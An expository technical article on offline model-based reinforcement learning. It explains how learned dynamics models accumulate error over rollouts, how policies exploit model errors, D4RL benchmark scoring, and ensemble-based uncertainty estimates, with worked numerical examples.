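# Overconfident learned dynamics models in model-based reinforcement learning, and penalties that keep policies near the data

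## Training a policy on recorded data with a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond to actions, then uses those predictions to work out how to act. A robot that can practise inside a learned model needs fewer trials on real hardware, and may need none if enough data have already been recorded. Problems arise where the data are sparse, because a neural network returns a definite prediction even for inputs unlike anything in its training data. A policy that learns to score well inside the model will tend to exploit predictions whose errors raise its score. A common remedy since 2020 has been to estimate where the model is unreliable and penalise the policy for going there. This penalty is added to a training procedure that already worked to some extent without it.

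### States, actions and returns

Walker2D, a standard test problem, simulates a two-legged figure that moves only in a vertical plane. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes its seven body parts (a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet) and the six hinges that connect them. The task is to walk forward by applying torques at the hinges. At each time step, the *state* $s$ is a list of numbers that describes the body, such as its height, joint angles and speeds. The *action* $a$ is the six torques, and the *reward* $r$ is a number that increases with forward speed. The physics simulator then computes the next state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is one *transition*. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a neural network. This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the next state depends only on the current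 state and action.

One fast lurch can earn a high reward and leave the robot on its face, so the quantity to maximize is a sum over time. The *return* from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1},$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with $\gamma = 0.99$: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no fixed end. It also amounts to assuming that the episode stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so a policy with $\gamma = 0.99$ plans as if it had roughly 100 steps to live.

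### Learning without further trials

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A robot learning to walk, for example, falls, updates its policy and tries again. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and has no further access to the environment. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) explains that this is attractive wherever experiments are expensive or dangerous, and gives robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as examples.

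The goal is to outperform the *behaviour policy*, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the log. This is possible because a log usually contains good fragments among the bad ones. *D4RL* (Fu et al., 2020) describes a dataset with some paths from A to B and others from B to C. An algorithm can join these into a path from A to C, even though the dataset contains no such path.

How far the policy can safely go depends on the *support* of the data, the region of states and actions that the recorded transitions cover. Suppose the walker's log came from a half-trained policy that shuffles along with its torso nearly upright. Upright states with small torques are then inside the support, and a 40-degree forward lean is outside it. An upright state combined with a violent kick is also outside if the behaviour policy never kicked, because support depends on the state and action together.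 Online, the robot would soon try the kick and fall, which would correct a wrong prediction about it, but offline training collects no new data, so the error remains.

### The Q-update and bootstrapping

Most algorithms in this area train a second network beside the policy. It estimates the *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The recursion for the return supplies the learning rule:

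$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in the next state. The term $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the target. For example, if $r = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$, the current estimate is 95 and the next-state estimate is 100, then the target is 101, and a step size of 0.1 moves the current estimate to 95.6.

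Updating one value estimate from another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. It allows updates before an episode ends, but it also passes errors from one estimate to the next. If the next-state estimate is 200 when the truth is 100, the same step moves $Q(s,a)$ to 105.5, and the error then spreads to the estimates for states that lead to $s$. Offline data make such errors likely because the log contains $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ but not $a'$. The policy chooses $a'$, which may well lie outside the support. Fu and colleagues note that standard algorithms can produce diverging Q-values even on expert trajectories.

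Model-free methods, which learn values directly from the log, usually keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) object that this also limits the policy to what the behaviour policy happened to do. They prefer to learn a model, partly because every transition then provides a training signal, even when rewards are rare, and partly because fitting a model is ordinary supervised learning, with no bootstrapped targets.

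### Fitting the dynamics model

A *dynamics model* is a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The architecture that most of the later methods inherit comes from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network has two outputs for every number in the state, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which together define a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over the next value. In practice the network predicts the change from the current state, which is easier to learn than the next state outright. Training is by maximum likelihood: it adjusts the weights so that the recorded next states become as probable as possible. For a single state variable this means minimizing, over all recorded transitions, the sum of

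$$\frac{\big(\mu(s,a) - s'\big)^2}{\sigma^2(s,a)} + \log \sigma^2(s,a).$$

The first term weights errors more heavily when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes needlessly large variance. If a prediction is off by 0.1, a variance of 0.01, which matches the squared error, gives a loss of $1 - 4.6 = -3.6$. An overconfident variance of 0.0001 gives $100 - 9.2 = 90.8$, and an overcautious variance of 1 gives 0.01. The loss therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily on the training data.

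The variance output captures *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the environment itself. Chua and colleagues deliberately introduced some by adding random noise to a simulated robot's chosen torques. The same state and chosen action then lead to different next states, and more data would not change that. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. The walker's 40-degree lean is an example, because the log contains no instance of it, though the physics there may be perfectly regular.

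A single network cannot reliably express epistemic uncertainty. The loss contains only recorded transitions, so it does not constrain $\sigma^2$ anywhere else. Away from the training data, Chua and colleagues observed that the predicted variance sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes exploded, so they bounded it by the smallest and largest values that occur in training. The bounds steady the predictions, but they also prevent the network from predicting much more variance for a wholly unfamiliar state than it did for its noisiest familiar one.

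Chua and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble* of networks, five in their experiments. They train each network on its own resampled copy of the data, built by drawing transitions at random with replacement. The networks learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful, but each extrapolates in its own way where there are none. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with inputs between $-2\pi$ and $-\pi$ and between $\pi$ and $2\pi$. The networks agree near the points and tend to differ far from them, though nothing in the training forces them to differ where data are missing. The spread in their predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

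Researchers usually check a trained network by measuring its prediction error on held-out data, perhaps a tenth of the total. This check is valid for a dynamics model, but it reveals little about how well the model predicts in situations outside the data, which a new policy may reach. The held-out transitions come from the same behaviour policy as the rest, so a low error shows only that the network predicts well on average in the situations that policy encountered. Two networks could agree on every state and action in a robot's log, and so have identical held-out errors, but disagree about a 40-degree lean that the log doesn't contain. If one predicts a fall and the other predicts that the robot shoots forward, a policy trained in the second may well learn to lean.

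### The base procedure

To train a policy on the learned model, Yu and colleagues start from MBPO (model-based policy optimization), an algorithm designed for the online setting. Its offline version runs as follows, with the designer's choices in italics.

1. Fit the ensemble to the recorded transitions. *Choice: the number and size of the networks, and whether to learn the reward or use a known formula.*
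2. Draw a start state from the recorded data. *Choice: which recorded states to favour.*
3. Roll the policy forward in the model for $k$ steps. The policy picks an action, one of the networks predicts the next state and reward, and that predicted state becomes the next input. Such a sequence of imagined steps is a *rollout*, and $k$ is its *horizon*. *Choice: the horizon, which matters because errors tend to grow as the model runs on its own output, and whether to break off early when the networks disagree.*
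4. Store the imagined transitions in a buffer of their own, separate from the recorded ones. *Choice: whether to keep the predicted reward as it stands or lower it where the model seems uncertain.*
5. Update the Q-values and the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions. *Choice: the proportions of the mixture, and any extra caution in the Q-values.*
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat. *Choice: when to stop, and which version of the policy to keep.*

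Online, MBPO would also periodically return to step 1 and refit the model with new data from the real environment. If the policy had reached states where the model predicts better outcomes than actually occur, the new data would include those states and the next fit would correct the predictions. Offline, the model is fit only once, so these errors remain.

### D4RL and the normalized score

Comparing such methods requires shared data and a reliable way to score the resulting policies. Scoring is difficult with real logs because someone must either run the new policy on the real system or estimate its return from data that other policies produced. Fu and colleagues considered the available estimators too unreliable for a benchmark, so D4RL pairs fixed datasets with simulators. The algorithm trains only on the dataset, and the simulator is then used to score the policy. The benchmark includes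 mazes, robot hands and driving, but work on learned models mostly uses three locomotion robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Each comes with several datasets, and Fu and colleagues trained the underlying policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm.

| Dataset | Source of the transitions | Walker2d transitions, original release |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialized policy | 1,000,000 |
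| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything recorded during training up to the medium level | 100,930 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and weaker data | 2,000,000 |

"Medium" nominally means about a third of expert performance, according to *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026). The datasets differ in breadth as much as in quality. Medium-replay is small but includes behaviour ranging from early stumbling to passable walking, while medium comes from one fixed policy and covers a narrow range of behaviour. Yu and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety in the medium data's actions makes it harder to learn a model that generalizes. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment, the source of aleatoric uncertainty, among the properties that their benchmark does not explore in depth.

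Results appear as a *normalized score*,

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference expert 100. For Walker2d, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives reference returns of 1.63 and 4592.3. The robot-learning project robomimic reports a return of 3806 for one algorithm on Walker2d medium, which works out at $100 \times 3804.37 / 4590.67 = 82.9$. A policy can score below 0 by doing worse than random or above 100 by beating the expert. The return in this formula is the plain sum of rewards over an episode, according to the D4RL documentation, although the algorithms themselves maximize a discounted one.

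Yu and colleagues used this scale to compare MBPO, which has no penalty, with SAC on twelve locomotion datasets. MBPO scored higher on eleven, including Walker2d medium-replay (22.2 against 3.5) and Hopper medium-replay (49.8 against 1.9). But SAC does poorly offline, so beating it shows little. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions, beat MBPO on five of the twelve datasets, including Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 111.9 against MBPO's 56.0.

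Those scores date from 2020 and use the first release of the data, which limits what they can be compared with. The locomotion datasets have versions v0, v1 and v2. According to the D4RL release notes, v2 fixed Hopper's performance and the stored position and velocity fields. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that v0 and v2 results are generally not comparable, and cites a well-known paper that compared its own v2 results with a competitor's v0 results. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) notes that papers do not always state which version they used. More recent model-based work, such as *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), uses v2, and *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) retrained older methods on v2 for a fair comparison.

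Reported scores for the same method can differ widely. Yu and colleagues reported 17.8 for their penalized method on Walker2d medium. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists 84.1 for that method from a later publication and 78.0 from its own runs. Retuning may account for some of the difference and the data for the rest, but one can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

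A newer collection, *Minari* (2026), regenerates the D4RL benchmark because the software behind it is no longer maintained. It reuses some of the old names for different data. The algorithms listed for its HalfCheetah "medium-v0" score between 87 and 96, while the four that robomimic tested on D4RL's HalfCheetah medium v2 score between 45 and 48.

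## How prediction errors grow along a rollout and how policies exploit them

Held-out error measures only single-step predictions from recorded states. In a rollout, every step after the first starts from a predicted state, so small errors can build into large ones, a problem called *compounding error*. The policy trains on these rollouts and shifts toward actions for which the model's errors raise the predicted return.

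### A bound on the error after k steps

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, with true next state $f(s,a)$ and predicted next state $\hat f(s,a)$. Start both from the same recorded state, apply the same actions to both, and let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the true state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. The standard bound needs two assumptions:

- The model's one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action.
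- The true dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, so two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart one step later. This $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics.

Adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_k, a_k)$ splits the next error into two parts:

$$e_{k+1} \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(\hat s_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{new error, at most } \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{old error, stretched to at most } L e_k}.$$

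Since $e_0 = 0$, the first error is at most $\varepsilon$, the second at most $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, the third at most $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon$, and in general

$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

For numbers, scale the state so that its typical range is about 1 and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a one-step error of 1%.

| $L$ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
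|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 1.87 | 455 |

With $L = 0.9$ the dynamics shrink old errors by a tenth at each step, and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$. With $L = 1$ the errors add up. With $L = 1.2$ the bound passes 1, the whole range of the state, at step 17. Halving the one-step error from 0.01 to 0.005 delays this by only four steps, to step 21. The bound of 455 at step 50 is larger than any error a robot's joints could produce, so it no longer rules anything out.

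In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove the same bound for random dynamics, measuring error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. They also show that $L$ can be the smaller of the constants for the true dynamics and the learned model, and that the bound is exact in the worst case for linear deterministic models.

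A single $L$ describes a walking robot only crudely, because $L$ is very large near foot contacts and may be modest elsewhere. If two states differ by a millimetre in the height of a foot, the foot may strike the floor one time step earlier in one rollout than in the other, and the velocities will then differ sharply. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such abrupt changes among the reasons why long uncorrected rollouts are fragile in contact-heavy tasks.

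### Why the bound is too kind outside the data

The first assumption is the weak one because held-out transitions can estimate $\varepsilon$ only where the log has data, but the bound applies that estimate to every predicted state, including states outside the log's coverage.

As an illustration, suppose the one-step error rises with distance from the data, as $\varepsilon + c \cdot \text{distance}$, and the true trajectory stays inside the data. The predicted state is then at most $e_k$ away from the data, so the new error at the next step is at most $\varepsilon + c\,e_k$. The recursion becomes

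$$e_{k+1} \le \varepsilon + (L + c)\,e_k,$$

which is the old bound with $L + c$ in place of $L$. With $c = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ as before:

| $L$ | Growth factor $L + c$ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.074 | 1.87 | 455 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.109 | 20.9 | about 500,000 |

The first row, for a system that damps its own disturbances, changes the most. Its bound was 0.1 at any horizon and now grows exponentially. At five steps the two tables barely differ, so a short test could easily miss the problem. The straight-line rise is a simplification, since in practice large errors tend to come as spikes (see "Estimating where the model is unreliable").

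*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the bound by instead adding and subtracting $\hat f(s_k, a_k)$, the model's prediction from the true state. This proof requires the model to be accurate only along the true trajectory, but $L$ becomes the Lipschitz constant of the learned model. A network that extrapolates steeply just outside its data has a large constant there, and the one-step error on recorded states doesn't reveal it. Asadi and colleagues report benefits from limiting this constant during training. Layer normalization of the model, covered in "Choosing where rollouts start and when they stop", may help in a related way.

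If the new policy's true trajectory also leaves the data, neither version helps much. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example, a four-room maze with a model that is perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Value estimates from fixed-length rollouts still diverged. The model's average error was not very informative, because the error that matters is the error at the states the policy goes on to visit.

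### What drives the error in practice

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured these effects in an artificial system whose stability they could set exactly. The state is three numbers and the action is one number. The next state is a matrix times the current state, plus the effect of the action and a little noise. They set all the matrix's eigenvalues to the same value. Disturbances eventually die out if that value is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For each value, they trained networks on 100 trajectories and plotted the squared error at each step on 100 others.

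| Property varied | Settings | Effect on multi-step error |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.01 to above 1 | Strongest effect: error settles when well below 1, worsens quickly near 1, diverges above 1 |
| Noise in the dynamics | none, the default, and multiples such as 10 and 15 | Raises the level of error (15-fold between the 10× and 15× settings) but does not speed up divergence |
| Size of the state | 3 to 81 numbers | Little, once the matrix is scaled to keep the dynamics similar |
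| Size of the network | one layer of 32 units up to three of 512 | Small |
| Training trajectories | up to 100 | Little gain after the first 10 |

For stable systems, the measured error soon levelled off instead of compounding, even in cases where the bound would grow without limit. The bound multiplies the error by the largest possible factor at every step, whereas a real disturbance may spread from one state variable to another once and then fade.

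The levelling off does not by itself mean that the model predicts well. Always predicting zero did about as well as the neural network on this system, presumably because a stable system settles near zero. Lambert and colleagues say that errors mostly level off only after the predictions have become useless for control. They found the same with the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, where the error stayed bounded because the system stays within bounds, not because the model tracked it.

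Each trajectory also had its own randomly drawn matrix and random response to actions, so no single network could have fitted them all. When Lambert and colleagues removed the effect of the actions, the error fell by a factor of about 100. The sizes of these effects may therefore not carry over to a robot whose physics stay the same across trajectories. The finding that stability matters is more credible because the bound also predicts it.

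They also tested three simulated robots: a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor and a reaching arm. No type of model was best on all three. Ensembles and networks that predict the change in state helped on some robots but not others, so a designer can't assume that the architecture from the previous section will be the most accurate for a new robot.

The result from Lambert and colleagues most relevant to offline training is in their appendix. Most tests feed the model the recorded actions, as the derivation above does. In the base procedure, the policy instead picks each action from the *predicted* state, so an error in the state also changes the action. When they recomputed the actions this way on the three robots, the error rose about tenfold, even though a policy that corrects disturbances could in principle have brought the trajectories back together.

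Prediction error also grew with the rollout horizon in later measurements. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) tracked the multi-step error of a model trained alongside a four-legged robot's policy. The error fell after the first iterations, as data accumulated, but it still grew with the horizon, which was the main reason for using short rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) varied the horizon on D4RL and concluded that compounding errors severely affect longer rollouts with one-step models. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) varied both the horizon and how often a measurement corrected the predicted state. The damage was greatest when the horizon was long and corrections were rare or absent. Rollouts in the base procedure get no corrections after the start state, so long ones fall into this worst case.

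### Predicting several steps at once

In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) avoid feeding predictions back into the model by training a separate function for each horizon. The first predicts the state after one action, the second predicts the state after two, and so on up to $H$. Every function takes the starting recorded state and the list of actions as input. During a rollout, the policy still needs the intermediate predictions to choose each next action, but the model never takes them as input.

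Using separate functions reduces the error in the predicted return. With a one-step model, an error at step $h$ shifts every later state and so affects all $H - h$ remaining rewards, whereas with separate functions it affects only one. For $H = 8$, this reduces the main term of Asadi and colleagues' bound from 28 units to 7. A second term, which covers the difficulty of learning from longer action lists, stays the same, and they expect it to be smaller. Their analysis is for deterministic dynamics, with an extension to random ones.

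The multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model on average over 100 runs on three small control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft). Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times the computation of training one, but rollouts take the same amount of computation with either model, and total running time stayed below twice that of the one-step model.

Newer versions predict the whole sequence with a single network. The D4RL comparison above tested one-step models against a diffusion model, which generates all the future states together. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, go further and have the policy choose a "chunk" of $H$ actions from the current state, so one pass through the model predicts all $H$ resulting states. This also avoids calling the model $H$ times in a row and passing gradients back through every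 call, which can make training unstable. The real robot carries out only the first action of each chunk before the policy chooses again, so it can still react. They tested the method on 19 simulated humanoid tasks and on a four-legged robot walking on two legs.

Those tests were online. Offline, data coverage is a harder problem for a model that takes action sequences. A single Walker2d action is 6 numbers, so a chunk of ten is 60. The log contains only the sequences the behaviour policy produced, and a new policy can easily combine familiar actions into a new sequence. A one-step model may handle that sequence well if each step is familiar, but a chunk model has to extrapolate. Predicting the whole chunk in one pass removes the error that comes from feeding predictions back, but the model can still be inaccurate where data are missing, and a policy can exploit those errors.

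### Model exploitation as selection on error

*Model exploitation* means that a policy scores well in the model because the model's errors raise the policy's predicted return. It happens even if the algorithm has no flaws and the model is right on average.

Suppose there are 100 policies, each with a true return of exactly 50. The model estimates each return with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for a policy picked at random is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the best-looking policy appears to earn about 75 when it actually earns 50. The highest estimate would be about 65 with 10 policies and about 82 with 1,000, so searching more policies increases the overestimate.

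Some policies are truly better than others, so the one that looks best is selected partly for its true return and partly for model errors in its favor. Suppose true returns also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 around 50. The best of 100 policies would then truly earn about 62.5 on average. If model errors have a standard deviation of 10, the policy that looks best appears to earn 78 but really earns about 56. If they have a standard deviation of 2, it appears to earn 63.5 and really earns 61.6. Training in a poor model can therefore still improve on a typical policy, which is consistent with the fairly good scores of unpenalized MBPO on some D4RL datasets. Model errors distort the estimate of the chosen policy's return more than they reduce the return itself.

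Gradient-based training searches much harder than picking the best of 100 candidates does. The model's errors are also correlated across policies, because similar policies visit similar states, where the model makes the same mistakes. The gradient can therefore lead toward policies that the model overrates more. If the model overrates a slightly stronger kick by a little and a much stronger kick by a lot, each update will strengthen the kick, and the policy will move steadily away from the data.

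Compounding makes exploitation worse, because longer rollouts lead to larger errors in predicted return, which give the policy more error to exploit. But a policy can exploit the model in a single step if the model badly overestimates the reward of one unfamiliar action.

### Why a fixed log makes exploitation worse

Refitting the model on new data tends to undo exploitation in online training, though not completely, and is impossible with a fixed log. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) trained MBPO on four simulated robots and compared the model's error on data from all past policies with its error on 1,000 fresh transitions from the current one. The model did well on the past data but noticeably worse on data from the current policy, the only one that generates rollouts. Training the model to convergence on the data it already had hardly helped, because it lacked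 data from the current policy.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In the method they call Batch, one collects transitions once, fits the best available model and finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ in that model. They count costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. If $J(\pi)$ is the true total discounted cost of a policy, then for any other policy $\pi'$

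$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the error from imperfect planning inside the model, $C$ is the range of the cost per step, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average one-step model error on the data, measured as a distance between probability distributions. The factor $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

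To see the effect of $c$, suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 1$, planning is perfect and the model error is 0.001. If both policies visit situations as often as they appear in the data, both ratios are 1 and the total cost of $\hat\pi$ is at most 9.9 higher than that of $\pi'$. If $\hat\pi$ visits some situation 20 times as often as it appears in the data, this bound rises to 104, which guarantees nothing because the maximum possible total cost is 100.

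A large $c_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that visits states where there are no data. A large $c_{\hat\pi}$ is more troubling because the learned policy results from planning and is not known in advance. Ross and Bagnell argue that the worst case is likely in practice, because the model may greatly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and planning then steers the policy there. If the policy reaches situations that the data never contain, the ratio is unbounded, and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data. They also constructed examples in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

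Their remedy was to gather more data in rounds, taking half of each round's new transitions from the original source and half from running the latest policy, then refitting the model on all the data so far. This removes the factor $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In the hovering tests, the iterative method did well with each of three data sources, while Batch did well with only one, given the same amount of data.

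That remedy isn't available in offline training. But Ross and Bagnell's result shows only that a policy can fail arbitrarily badly. If such failure were normal, unpenalized MBPO's scores on D4RL would be hard to explain.

### How to test for both problems

Compounding can be measured with the log alone:

1. Set aside whole trajectories before training the model. Randomly chosen transitions won't do, because the test needs unbroken sequences, and because neighbouring transitions are so alike that a random split makes the test too easy.
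2. Start the model at many points along these trajectories, feed it the recorded actions, and compare the predicted with the recorded state after 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps. Divide each state variable by its spread in the data so that fast-changing velocities don't swamp the joint angles.
3. Plot the error against the horizon. The median alone can hide a minority of rollouts that go badly wrong, so plot a high percentile too, as Lambert and colleagues do with the 95th.
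4. Add a trivial baseline, such as predicting that the state stays the same. Beyond the horizon at which the model no longer beats the baseline, its predictions are of little use.

A test of the model's prediction error should use the same horizon and the same corrections as the training rollouts. If those rollouts run for five steps without correction, the test should measure the error after five uncorrected steps.

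Like single-step held-out error, this curve measures the model's error only under the behaviour policy. Where a simulator exists, one can check the model under the new policy directly by running that policy from the same states in both the model and the simulator and comparing the total reward over the same number of steps. D4RL's locomotion datasets store the positions and velocities needed to set the simulator to a recorded state.

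It helps to repeat this comparison throughout training. Suppose both returns start near 40. If the predicted return climbs to 90 while the real one rises to 55 and then falls, the policy is exploiting the model. If the predictions are too high and too low by similar amounts, the model is inaccurate but the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit its errors. A large error in the predicted state may be harmless if the error in the return is small, as when the model mispredicts a joint angle that hardly affects speed.

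Both returns should be sums of rewards, without learned Q-values. Q-values can explode even when the model is perfect (see "Overestimated values at the ends of short rollouts"), and including them would make that failure look like model exploitation.

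## Estimating where the model is unreliable

An offline algorithm has no simulator during training, so it needs a score that tends to be high where the model is wrong. It must be able to compute this score for any imagined transition using only the model and the logged data. Most methods compute the score from the ensemble, while some instead measure how far the transition is from the logged data. The algorithm uses the score to lower the reward or end the rollout (see "Penalizing uncertain transitions" and "Choosing where rollouts start and when they stop").

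### Estimates from an ensemble

Suppose that each network $i$ in an ensemble of $N$ predicts a Gaussian $p_i$ over the next state, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) computed the main uncertainty estimates from the same networks to compare them fairly.

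| Estimate | Formula | Source | Uncertainty it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | $\max_i \lVert \sigma_i \rVert$ | MOPO | Aleatoric |
| Largest difference of means | $\max_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$ | MOReL, another offline method from 2020 | Epistemic |
| Ensemble standard deviation | $\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2}$ | General work on ensembles | Both |
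| Log-likelihood variance | $\mathrm{Var}_i\,[\log p_i(s')]$, with $s'$ drawn from one network | A method for camera images | Mostly epistemic |
| Leave-one-out divergence | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j \,\Vert\, p_{-j})$, with $j$ chosen at random | A method for online training | Mostly epistemic |

In the last row, $p_{-j}$ is a single Gaussian fitted to all the networks except $j$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Lu and colleagues also test the square of the ensemble standard deviation, the ensemble variance, which splits into two parts:

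$$\underbrace{\tfrac1N\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\tfrac1N\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between the means}}.$$

Suppose the next state is one number and five networks each predict it with a standard deviation of 0.2. At an input inside the data, their means nearly agree. At an input outside the data, their means are 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, 1.0 and 1.8. The average is 1.3 and the squared differences from it add up to 1.80, so the variance of the means is 1.80/5 = 0.36 and their standard deviation is 0.60. Adding the predicted noise variance of 0.04 gives a total standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.36+0.04}=0.63$. The last column shows another input outside the data, where the networks agree but are all wrong.

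| | Inside the data | Outside, networks disagree | Outside, networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 | 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, 1.0, 1.8 | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 |
| True next value | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Error of the average prediction | 0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Largest predicted deviation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Largest difference of means | 0.04 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
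| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Log-likelihood variance, at the first network's mean | near 0 | 16 | near 0 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | near 0 | 0.8 to 3.1 | near 0 |

The two estimates at the bottom of the table are fragile even where they respond to the input. If every network predicted a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the log-likelihood variance in the middle column would rise from 16 to 256, while the ensemble standard deviation would barely change. The leave-one-out divergence ranges from 0.8 to 3.1 for the same input, depending on which network the algorithm leaves out.

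The ensemble standard deviation includes predicted noise, so it penalizes noisy inputs even when the data covers them well. This matters little on D4RL's locomotion tasks, whose dynamics are deterministic, but for a system with random dynamics, a designer may want to use only the disagreement between the models' predicted means.

### How all the networks can be wrong together

Every ensemble estimate in the table misses the third case. Resampling the log adds no new transitions, so disagreement measures only how much the prediction depends on the starting weights and the resampling. If the architecture and training procedure lead all the networks to the same extrapolation, the disagreement is small even if that extrapolation is wrong.

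One such shared tendency is to fit smooth functions. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy system whose next state, for some actions, jumps from 0 to 1 as the current state passes 0.5. Standard networks predicted values in between, which the system never produces. Five such networks would presumably all smooth over the jump in much the same way. Foot contacts cause similar jumps in a walking robot. Predicted noise may help near such jumps, because the recorded transitions there include both outcomes. A network trained by maximum likelihood should widen its Gaussian to cover them.

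Lu and colleagues point to another possible cause, *feature collapse*, in which a network's internal layers map inputs that are far apart to nearly the same representation. The network then treats an unfamiliar state like a familiar one, and if all the networks do this, their predictions will agree.

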